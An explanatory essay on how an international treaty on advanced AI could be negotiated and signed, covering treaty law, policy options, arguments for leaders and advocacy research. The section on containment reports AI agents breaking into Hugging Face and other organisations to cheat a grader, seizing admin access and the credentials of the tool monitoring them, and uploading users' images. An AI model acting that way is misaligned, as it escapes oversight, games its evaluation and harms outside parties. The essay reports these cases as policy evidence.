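# Getting governments to sign an international agreement on advanced AI risks

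## How a treaty comes to be signed

An international agreement on advanced AI would be a treaty in which governments accept limits on how anyone under their authority builds or uses the most capable AI systems. By 2024 Pope Francis and The Elders, a group of former politicians, had both called for a binding treaty, and serving heads of government joined them in 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, gave the usual reasons for a treaty at a UN Security Council meeting that September: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems. Sceptics doubt that rival powers would comply with such a treaty or that inspectors could tell whether they did, and some think the danger is too speculative to justify the limits.

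The agreement would have to go through the same stages as any other treaty, and its advocates would need to persuade different people at each stage.

### From proposal to binding treaty

Most of the rules for making treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so a "convention", "protocol" or "pact" can be a treaty. Treaties can be slow to take effect. A UN conference adopted this one in May 1969, and it took effect in January 1980.

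The process starts when enough governments consider an issue a matter for diplomacy. AI has reached that point. During the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But mentioning AI in a speech commits a leader to very little, and the count does not separate leaders who want a treaty from those who want more data centres.

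Next, somebody has to choose a forum, and with it the rule for agreeing on a text. By default, all the states that draft a treaty must consent to its wording. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority picks another rule. Some standing bodies require consensus, so any one state can block a decision. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work this way, and in November 2026 states only extended them to 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. A government can avoid this veto by inviting like-minded states to its own conference, but the states that stay away have no say in the text and less reason to join later.

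Negotiators can draft the whole agreement at once, or they can start with a framework convention, which sets aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* describes the framework approach as simpler and faster, and as used mainly for environmental treaties. Drafters must also decide whether to allow reservations, which let a state exempt itself from particular provisions. Reservations make a treaty easier to join but reduce the obligations of the states that make them.

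Adoption fixes the text of a treaty but does not bind any state. States then sign the treaty and later ratify it, formally consenting to its obligations. The interval between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home, often from parliament, and to pass any laws the treaty requires.

A state that ratifies a treaty may not be bound by it at once, because the treaty still has to enter into force. If the text doesn't say when this happens, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. Most treaties with many members instead require a set number of ratifications, and some also require ratification by particular kinds of state. An AI treaty could use such a minimum participation clause to require ratification by both the United States and China. Willing states would then never have to hold back under the treaty while the two leaders in AI raced ahead,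 but either of the two could keep it from entering into force by not ratifying.

States that did not sign at first can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Until they join, the treaty creates no obligations for them (Article 34). A state that stays out can therefore free-ride, gaining safety from other states' restraint while giving up nothing itself.

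### What a signature commits a state to

When a treaty requires ratification, a signatory has not yet agreed to carry out its terms. Article 18 requires it only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose", and this obligation ends if it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party (a state that has consented to a treaty in force).

Suppose a treaty banned training runs that used more than a certain amount of computing power. A signatory that had not ratified it could keep running its data centres as before. But if it rushed through one enormous run to have the model before the ban took effect, the other signatories could accuse it of defeating the treaty's purpose. They would have trouble proving this, because Article 18 contains no test for which acts do so.

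A signature can bind a state at once, without a separate ratification step, if the treaty says so (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Article 12). Governments use this mostly for routine business between two countries. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers need no special authorisation to sign (Article 7), which is one reason campaigns want to reach them in person. But a leader who signs cannot promise that the legislature will approve the treaty.

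The United States is the standard example of the gap between signing and ratifying. Ratification there needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so an advocate who has won over the president may still need 67 senators. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. In 2019 President Trump announced that the country would withdraw from the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had signed but never ratified. Both cases appear in *Signed but Not Sealed*, a study by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues from a two-day research sprint that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026. The study used a database of 128 arms control agreements to examine why some signatories never ratify. It compared treaties by the number of verification mechanisms (the means by which states check on one another), by whether they had procedures for compliance and disputes, and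 by whether they had two members or many. None of these features had a statistically significant link with the gap between signing and ratifying. If anything, the gap was slightly smaller for treaties with stricter verification.

This is mildly good news for anyone who wants inspections in an AI treaty, because it counts against the fear that strict checks deter states. But the evidence is weak, because the team counted mechanisms without measuring how intrusive each one was, and a handful of treaties account for most of the gap. Their preferred explanation, domestic politics, comes from earlier literature and single cases, and they did not test it with their data. For China, where no opposition party can hold up a vote, they point to strategic calculation and to bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies.

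### Declarations

Many of the documents leaders have signed on AI are political declarations, not treaties. A political declaration records what its signatories hope or intend to do, without creating legal duties. The United Nations Treaty Collection explains that diplomats often choose the word "declaration" to signal this. But the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, because a document's legal status depends on whether the states meant to bind themselves, not on its title.

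The Paris Call, which President Macron of France launched on 9 November 2026, is worded much like a treaty. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories "commit" to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results and strengthen warnings of serious incidents, and developers promised ways to shut down their models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). But the Dutch government filed its copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as a "diplomatic statement". Ten companies signed alongside six states, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), whereas the Vienna Convention covers only treaties between states. The text sets no shared limits on risk,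 and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it lacks teeth.

The advantage of a declaration is that governments can sign it quickly. Two weeks after the launch, Macron said in a message that 18 heads of state and government had signed, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). No treaty collects ratifications at that rate. A declaration can make a later treaty easier by getting governments used to common terms and regular meetings. Governments can also use it as an excuse not to negotiate a treaty, and it is hard to tell at the time which is happening.

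### What an agreement might limit, and who holds the levers

*International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, set out three places where binding rules could apply. The simplest option is for states to prohibit particular uses, much as the European Union's AI Act bans social scoring. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar proposal to the Security Council meeting in September 2026. He suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. But a ban on uses addresses people who misuse a system, and does little about a system that malfunctions or escapes its developers' control while doing a permitted job.

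Rules on development would address that danger. They could require developers to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft, pass safety tests before release, or notify other states, or even get their approval, before starting a large training run. Since small models pose little risk, negotiators would have to agree on a threshold above which the rules apply and revise it as the technology changes.

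The remaining option is to control chips. Baker regards compute as the most practical input to control because chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects that inspectors can count and track and exporters can withhold. Members could also use chip controls to enforce the treaty's other rules, by refusing to sell to states that broke the treaty or stayed outside it. Steps against states outside the treaty are called non-party measures.

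Some governments' signatures matter far more than others. Private companies build nearly all frontier models, and a treaty reaches them mainly through the governments that have jurisdiction over them. The leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, and their closest competitors are mostly Chinese. If neither the United States nor China joined, a treaty would not cover the largest training runs, even if it had a hundred members.

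Making advanced chips depends on a slightly longer list. American firms, Nvidia above all, design most of the chips that train frontier models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, South Korean firms supply much of the specialised memory, and Japan provides materials and equipment that are hard to replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so the Netherlands matters more here than its size suggests. Taiwan is not a UN member and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so a treaty open only to UN members would leave out the place where most of these chips are made.

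Countries without AI laboratories or chip plants can still set conditions for selling in their markets. Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can sell in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants any AI model her country buys to come with a switch that lets her government cut it off. A small country can't achieve much by setting such a condition alone, but a bloc of countries with large markets might, though only if its members would really go without the product.

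### Three choices for advocates

Advocates of a treaty have to choose which arguments to make first. Loss of control threatens the country that builds a system as much as its rivals, so it is a natural argument to make to a great power, provided that the leader believes it. The threat of biological weapons needs less explaining. For a small state, the strongest argument may be Mottley's at a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, that countries like hers often have no say in rules that affect them. The first argument also tends to shape the treaty. A leader persuaded by the risk of misuse will want to ban certain uses, and may see no need to limit training.

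The choice of which states to approach first leads to three routes:

- **The United States and China first:** the two agree on limits between themselves, then invite or press the rest to join.
- **Willing states first:** a group made up largely of middle powers, states with diplomatic or economic weight that are neither the United States nor China, signs early and leaves the treaty open to others.
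- **All states through the UN:** every government has a seat from the beginning, and the text emerges from a negotiation among all of them.

Baker thought that a small group of countries would almost certainly agree sooner than the whole world, and that the pace of AI was a strong reason to prefer a small group. He also warned that countries left out of such a treaty would see it as less legitimate, and recommended that its founders commit to a global regime and let any state join that accepts the rules. He cites as a precedent the 1990 chemical weapons accord between the United States and the Soviet Union, which came three years before the worldwide Chemical Weapons Convention. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because multilateral talks on the convention had already been under way in Geneva for years. Baker's small group was also the United States and its allies, which together hold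 most of the chip supply, while middle powers acting without Washington would start with much less.

Reluctant states decline to sign, delay, or sign only after others have weakened the text. The other states can wait for them, accept the weaker text, go ahead without them and hope they join later, adopt measures that put non-parties at a disadvantage, or offer incentives to join. Baker suggests a bargain modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states that accept the restrictions gain access to the most advanced systems for public services and economic development. That might attract a country with no AI industry of its own, but it offers nothing to the two countries that already own the systems.

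### Where things stand

At the end of November 2026, no binding treaty aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier AI existed, and no formal negotiation of one had begun. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In September, leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), and the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed the Barbados summit by appealing to member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wants it ready within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The appeal is political and not binding, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence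 of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to find governments willing to take it up.

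## The arguments for leaders, in order of priority

Advocates who get a short meeting with a head of government can order their arguments in two ways. The first is by logical dependence, so that each conclusion serves as a premise for the next. A leader has no reason to care how inspectors would count chips until she believes that somebody is building something worth inspecting. The second is by effect on the listener, starting with what the leader already fears and filling in the logic afterwards. A minister whose hospitals have just been disrupted by hackers for a week will listen to an argument about cyberattacks, wherever it falls in the logical order.

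Ranked by dependence, the case for an agreement has seven steps:

1. Companies aim to build systems more capable than people, and progress is fast.
2. They cannot yet reliably keep such systems within bounds.
3. The harm would reach states that had abstained.
4. Winning the race would not protect the winner.
5. States can check whether others keep to agreed limits.
6. Members of an agreement would keep today's useful AI.
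7. Delay removes options.

This order is a reconstruction from advocates' writings, which do not set it out in quite this form. One main source is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. The other is a 2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion by Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI.

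A leader who gave each step in this long chain an 80 per cent chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones were, would give the whole chain only about a 21 per cent chance. Advocates therefore do better to argue that there is a risk of disaster than that disaster is certain, since a leader can want protection from a disaster without thinking it likely.

### Companies aim past human ability

The companies' own statements support the first half of this claim. Miotti quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, calling it "a superintelligence research company". On speed, Scher and colleagues point out that within five years AI went from failing to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. They also cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI will be able to automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

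The 2026 evidence is mostly about hacking. In April Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it was so good at cyberattacks. According to Miotti's Persuasion essay, the head of the US National Security Agency said that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. OpenAI later rated Astra its first model with "critical" cyber capability. The company says that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (ITWeb, *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*).

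But a system can be superb at hacking without surpassing people at everything else. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is a tool like electricity or the internet, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical summary of their essay, they also find the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and expect AI to affect society slowly, because people take time to adopt new methods.

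Advocates can avoid the argument about the word by defining the technology by what it could do. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book co-written by Nate Soares of MIRI, defines it as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This is clear enough, though nobody could safely test whether a system meets the definition. The point about slow adoption is weaker than it first appears, because a system can be dangerous before customers adopt it. The agents that caused the worst incidents of 2026 were running inside the companies that made them.

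Advocates may not persuade many people by citing early dates for advanced AI alone. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave survey respondents forecasts that put the arrival of "transformative AI" anywhere from 2026 to 2060. The shorter timelines made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The study was about jobs, so it is only weak evidence about support for an international agreement.

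### Developers cannot reliably contain what they build

Training a modern AI model adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Its developers do not write its behaviour line by line, and they cannot tell from the numbers why it acts as it does. Until 2026, the evidence that this causes trouble came largely from laboratory tests and fairly small mishaps.

Then in July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, traces the break-in to an earlier training run, in which copies of an unreleased model faced an impossible problem and began leaving one another notes on an internal server. They had internet access within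 two weeks and administrator access within six, and OpenAI noticed only when they crashed the server.

Later, OpenAI gave its agents nearly 900 security puzzles, a fifth of which no model had solved. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems in about five days. They did this to learn how the automatic grader worked so they could cheat it. Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. Some days later, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and obtained the credentials for the security tool meant to monitor them.

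Anthropic then reviewed its own systems and admitted that its models had broken into three outside organisations, according to DT Next's *Loss of control*. ITWeb reports that a database in Vienna has recorded 30 incidents with autonomous agents since 2022. The true number is probably much higher, since OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms.

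The best-known objection comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for the work behind today's AI. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called the incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the environments meant to isolate AI systems during testing. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, likewise said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. If they are right, the remedy is better security engineering, which a company can do without a treaty.

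LeCun is right about much of this. The agents were still working on the tasks that OpenAI had set, and there is little evidence that they had lasting goals of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor make both points in a newer essay, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. But they revised some of their earlier assumptions, because companies had applied basic controls less well than they expected and agents had become better at exploiting weak ones. And "exactly what they've been asked to do" goes too far, since nobody asked the agents to attack another company. METR, a research group that helped investigate the break-in, wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,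 METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Finding out whether training reinforced the behaviour would show whether better sandboxes are enough.

A leader doesn't have to wait for that answer. If the accident was preventable and one of the world's leading developers failed to prevent it, then developers cannot currently keep their systems within bounds reliably, which is all this step claims. LeCun's diagnosis can even support a modest international agreement. In October, according to CNA, some 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. LeCun did not sign. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy at the European Commission, said that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

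His diagnosis does weaken the case for a ban. The Indian Express sensibly suggests that the argument for slowing AI development becomes much stronger if capable systems start to defeat serious attempts to control them. The Hugging Face break-in is not an example of this, because the attempt to contain the agents was not serious enough.

### The harm would reach states that abstained

AI agents have already targeted governments that had no part in building them. One target was an Australian government website containing health information. Reports also describe attempts on the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and more than 16,500 scans aimed at the United Nations. Dickinson Wright, a law firm, lists these cases in its briefing *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). In March, Fortune (2026) described a Chinese agent that had diverted computing power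 to mine cryptocurrency. Advocates can cite the Chinese case in Washington and the OpenAI cases in Beijing.

Sceptics can answer that hacking across borders is an old problem, which states already handle with criminal law, sanctions and lawsuits. To argue from a website scan to a catastrophe, advocates need an estimate of how likely a far more capable system is to escape control for good, and the estimates are opinions. LeCun is not worried at all, but Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at every task, so most gave less. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of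 machine learning researchers with a median of 5 per cent.

MIRI replies that even a small chance of extinction is intolerable by the standards of other industries. Regulators impose strict safeguards against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The comparison is fair about the stakes, but nuclear regulators have decades of operating records, and no such records exist for superintelligence. Governments that want a common starting point can use the International AI Safety Report, which reviews published research. Bengio chairs the report, and its advisory panel includes experts from some 30 countries.

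This step matters most to countries with no AI industry, because if the danger is real, staying out of AI development won't protect them.

### Winning the race would not protect the winner

Miotti argues in Persuasion that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a superintelligence, because it would pursue its own objectives, unlike nuclear weapons, whose use people control. Leaders of great powers tend to think of AI as a contest, but if Miotti is right, winning it would not serve their countries' interests.

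This step in the argument has the least evidence because it concerns systems that do not exist. The closest example is the last part of the Hugging Face affair, in which OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's own clusters.

A president might accept all this and still prefer to race. She might expect her country's engineers to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, perhaps by getting early AI systems to do the research. She might also think that letting a rival win would be worse than taking the risk of winning herself. Scher and colleagues answer that an AI capable enough to solve alignment may not be safe enough to rely on. According to DT Next, Soares thinks alignment is ultimately an engineering challenge and so can be solved, but that it will take time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the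 nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A US president may therefore have little time for safety work if she wants to stay ahead, but she would also lose her lead quickly by pausing alone.

Another argument is suited to a president who does not believe in the extinction risk from AI. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, control might rest with between one and ten people, and the president would probably not be among them.

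### Race or hold: an illustrative example

A simple game with invented numbers shows how belief in the danger changes what two rival powers should do. Each power chooses either to race towards superintelligence or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 4. But if either races, a catastrophe happens with probability *p*, and each power gets −100 instead.

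| Outcome for one power | No risk (*p* = 0) | 10% risk (*p* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 6 | 6 |
| It races, the rival holds | 10 | −1 |
| It holds, the rival races | 0 | −10 |
| Both race | 4 | −6.4 |

If there is no risk, each power does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 10 rather than 6 if the rival holds, and 4 rather than 0 if the rival races. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both therefore race and get 4 each, although they would get 6 each if both held.

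With some risk, racing alone is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. That falls below 6 once *p* exceeds 4/110, about 3.6 per cent. Above that point, a power that expects its rival to hold should hold too. But if it expects the rival to race, racing is worth 4 − 104*p* and holding is worth −100*p*, so racing is better for any *p* below 1. A power that holds back alone is exposed to the same catastrophe and forgoes the prize if the catastrophe does not come.

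A leader who comes to believe in the danger has a reason to want an agreement, but no reason to stop on her own. She needs assurance that the rival will stop too, though the larger she thinks the risk is, the less assurance she needs. If she puts the risk at 5 per cent, she should stop only if she is at least 72 per cent confident that the rival will. At 10 per cent she needs about 34 per cent confidence, and at 20 per cent about 15. Convincing both leaders that the risk is large can therefore replace some of the inspection they would otherwise need.

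The argument that the risk is real has to persuade both leaders. If one believes that the risk is zero, she will race whatever the other does, and the other should then race too, however worried he is. This is a current problem, since ITWeb reports that President Trump rejects what he calls "overly burdensome regulation" of AI.

The result changes if two racers create more danger than one, as could happen if competition leaves less time for safety work. The New Indian Express reports that the time the UK's AI Security Institute has to test models before release has shrunk from five weeks to five days. If one racer creates a 10 per cent risk and a second raises it above about 13.5 per cent, holding becomes the best choice even against a rival who races, so restraint no longer depends on an agreement. If one racer is nearly safe but two are not, the game becomes chicken, in which each power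 wants to race while the other holds.

The game leaves out a lot, including other countries, secret programmes and the chance to change course halfway. A leader who thinks losing to the rival would be almost as bad as extinction would put very different numbers in the table, and would prefer to hold only if the risk were much higher.

### States can check whether others keep the limits

If leaders need assurance, the case for an agreement rests mainly on verification. Advocates' best evidence that verification is possible is the physical scale of frontier AI, which takes thousands of chips, housed in data centres that draw as much power as small cities. Miotti's Persuasion essay cites the Federation of American Scientists, which used freely available satellite images to map the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025.

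A satellite can show that a data centre exists but not what its computers are doing. Inspectors would need access to the chips to find that out, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices. They would also have to find the chips that companies have already bought. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations, arguing that each great power would assume the other was hiding chips.

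Better algorithms are a harder problem because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues report that this requirement has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would drop to a hundredth in a little over four years. Inspectors who began with a few very large sites would have to monitor smaller and smaller ones, and eventually perhaps home computers. Monitoring home computers might be impossible, and it would be wrong even if it were possible.

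MIRI proposes restricting some AI research as well as the chips. Its researchers admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. One objection is that a government could use the same powers to watch and silence people. MIRI replies that superintelligence in the hands of a few would be a greater threat to freedom, which is persuasive only to someone who already thinks superintelligence is coming.

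The claim that states can check compliance is therefore strongest for limits on very large training runs over the next few years, and much weaker for a halt that has to last for decades.

### Members keep today's useful AI

The proposals would not require hospitals and banks to switch off their software, though a leader who hears "ban" may imagine that they would. Under MIRI's plan, people could keep using current models, and developers could keep building specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website includes the aim of preserving AI's benefits in its preamble and would allow exceptions for medical technology.

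The agreement would let countries keep today's AI, but they would have to give up future systems. Scher and colleagues concede that it would forgo useful capabilities, end the US lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Its limit on training is also low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as much computing power as the limit would allow, so a member state could keep running the model but could not train another on that scale.

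LeCun worries that large technology companies will shape AI rules to keep out new competitors, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*. A cap on training would at least bind the largest companies first, because only they can afford the largest runs. But it would also tend to preserve the current ranking, with American firms at the top. A government that hopes to build its own AI industry has reason to dislike that, and an offer to let it keep using other countries' models may not make up for it.

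### Delay removes options

Leaders have a reason to agree on limits soon, because limits become harder to check as the cost of building advanced AI falls. Miotti warned in Persuasion that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence could become too small to monitor, which might put it within reach of terrorists. MIRI says countries may start building secret facilities once they grasp what is at stake. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, a treaty would have to control everyone who has a copy, not just training.

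*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the people who investigated the attack, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Critics can reply that advocates could say this every year. Waiting also has value because evidence accumulates, and rules written in a panic may fit the technology badly. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions will have time to adapt, and a treaty now would give up real benefits to avoid an imaginary danger. Scher and colleagues respond that nobody can predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so the choice is between stopping too early and stopping too late. That is true, but it doesn't determine when stopping would be too early.

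Leaders can avoid some of this by acting in stages, though advocates disagree about whether they should. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, as earlier arms control did, and moving to the full halt as political will grows. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website advises against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. The staged approach is much easier for a half-persuaded leader to accept.

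### Extinction first, or cyberattack first

Miotti and MIRI share nearly all these premises but begin their arguments differently. Miotti's Persuasion essay starts with Mythos and its cyberattacks, which officials in Washington were already discussing. It then says that the real threat is much worse, and covers extinction, the lack of any technical solution, the chips that inspectors could track and the shrinking time left to act. It leaves out the reassurance about today's AI. MIRI's paper starts with extinction, then treats other dangers, such as war, unemployment and biological weapons, as lesser ones that humanity could probably survive. It does note that those dangers might bring in people who do not worry about losing control. The preamble of the draft treaty on the book's website is starker still, opening with the prospect of "the deaths of all people". The approaches differ partly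 because Miotti was writing for general readers and MIRI for specialists in AI policy.

There is a good case for opening with extinction, because the first argument tends to shape the treaty. According to Miotti, the Trump administration responded to Mythos by setting up voluntary reviews of models before release and using export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's models. Those are reasonable responses to a cyberweapon, but they do nothing to stop a company from building something more powerful, and the export controls treat other countries as a threat instead of as partners.

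Critics of the extinction argument say that it helps the companies. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, told The Indian Express that "catastrophic framing relocates regulation into the future tense". She also argued that if only a technology's builders can understand it, they get to define its risks. LeCun told Forlini that talk of extinction frightens the public and harms everybody. People who emphasize nearer harms also have an advantage, because some of those harms have already happened.

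### What tests of these framings have found

Hoes and Gilardi tested one part of this dispute, whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each group saw five news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, except for a control group that saw no headlines.

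The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The third and largest study did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

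That is good evidence that extinction talk doesn't distract individuals, but it does not settle Molnar's complaint, which is about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that such talk might still affect what regulators fund and attend to.

Even an argument that does no harm may not be the best one to open with. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, to find which would make Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each of the 1,063 respondents saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle and appealed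 most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

The method ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show that the extinction messages failed to persuade, only that people found others more compelling. The researchers also work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, and the result supports the strategy they recommend. Extinction does better when people are asked simply whether they agree with a statement about it, although those who agree may not act on it. A July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters found that 70 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

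Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test in October 2025, before the Hugging Face attack. They had argued that people discount dangers for which they have no example. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious came close to testing that idea with focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions as they listened. Engagious reports the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

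In the July round, the script backed its warnings of catastrophe with statements by Elon Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the statements with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard of. It reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect". The order that worked with all four groups was present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then Hugging Face, then future catastrophe, and finally specific rules.

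This is close to Miotti's order, with a real incident used to lead people from what they know to what they doubt. The evidence is suggestive at best. Engagious does not say how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the Hugging Face story may not be the only reason for the improvement.

All these studies tested members of the public. A head of government has intelligence briefings and a rival to think about, and may respond quite differently. In the focus groups, some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

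## Campaigns that brief lawmakers and leaders

Two campaigns have been learning in person how politicians respond to these arguments. ControlAI meets as many legislators as it can and asks each for public support, while the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI concentrates on about a dozen people who might sway President Trump. The coalition is named after a failed 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control.

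### Inside a ControlAI briefing

ControlAI began in late 2024 with no contacts in the British Parliament. Its advisers wrote to legislators they had never met, followed up until they got a reply, and tried to end each meeting by asking for an introduction to a colleague. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the meetings that one adviser, García Martínez, held up to May 2025. Just over a third of the people she briefed were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

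She had 45 minutes with each. She opened by quoting the 2023 statement in which scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", and handed over the list of signatories. If she had opened with her own claim that AI might wipe out humanity, the listener would have expected her, a stranger from a campaign group, to prove it. She explained who Hinton and Bengio were and pointed out Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Some lawmakers remarked that even Bill Gates was on the list.

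The obvious next question was why people would sign such a warning about their own product. That let her explain how little developers understand of the systems they "grow" from data. She compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which makers have to show are safe before anyone uses them. A YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87 per cent of Britons wanted the same rule for AI, suggested that voters would approve. Lawmakers also liked newspaper cuttings and often asked to keep them. She ended by asking them to sign ControlAI's own statement. She kept about 80 per cent of the pitch fixed and used the rest to try out new examples. Legislators' staff were the best people to test these on, because they said frankly what they had not understood.

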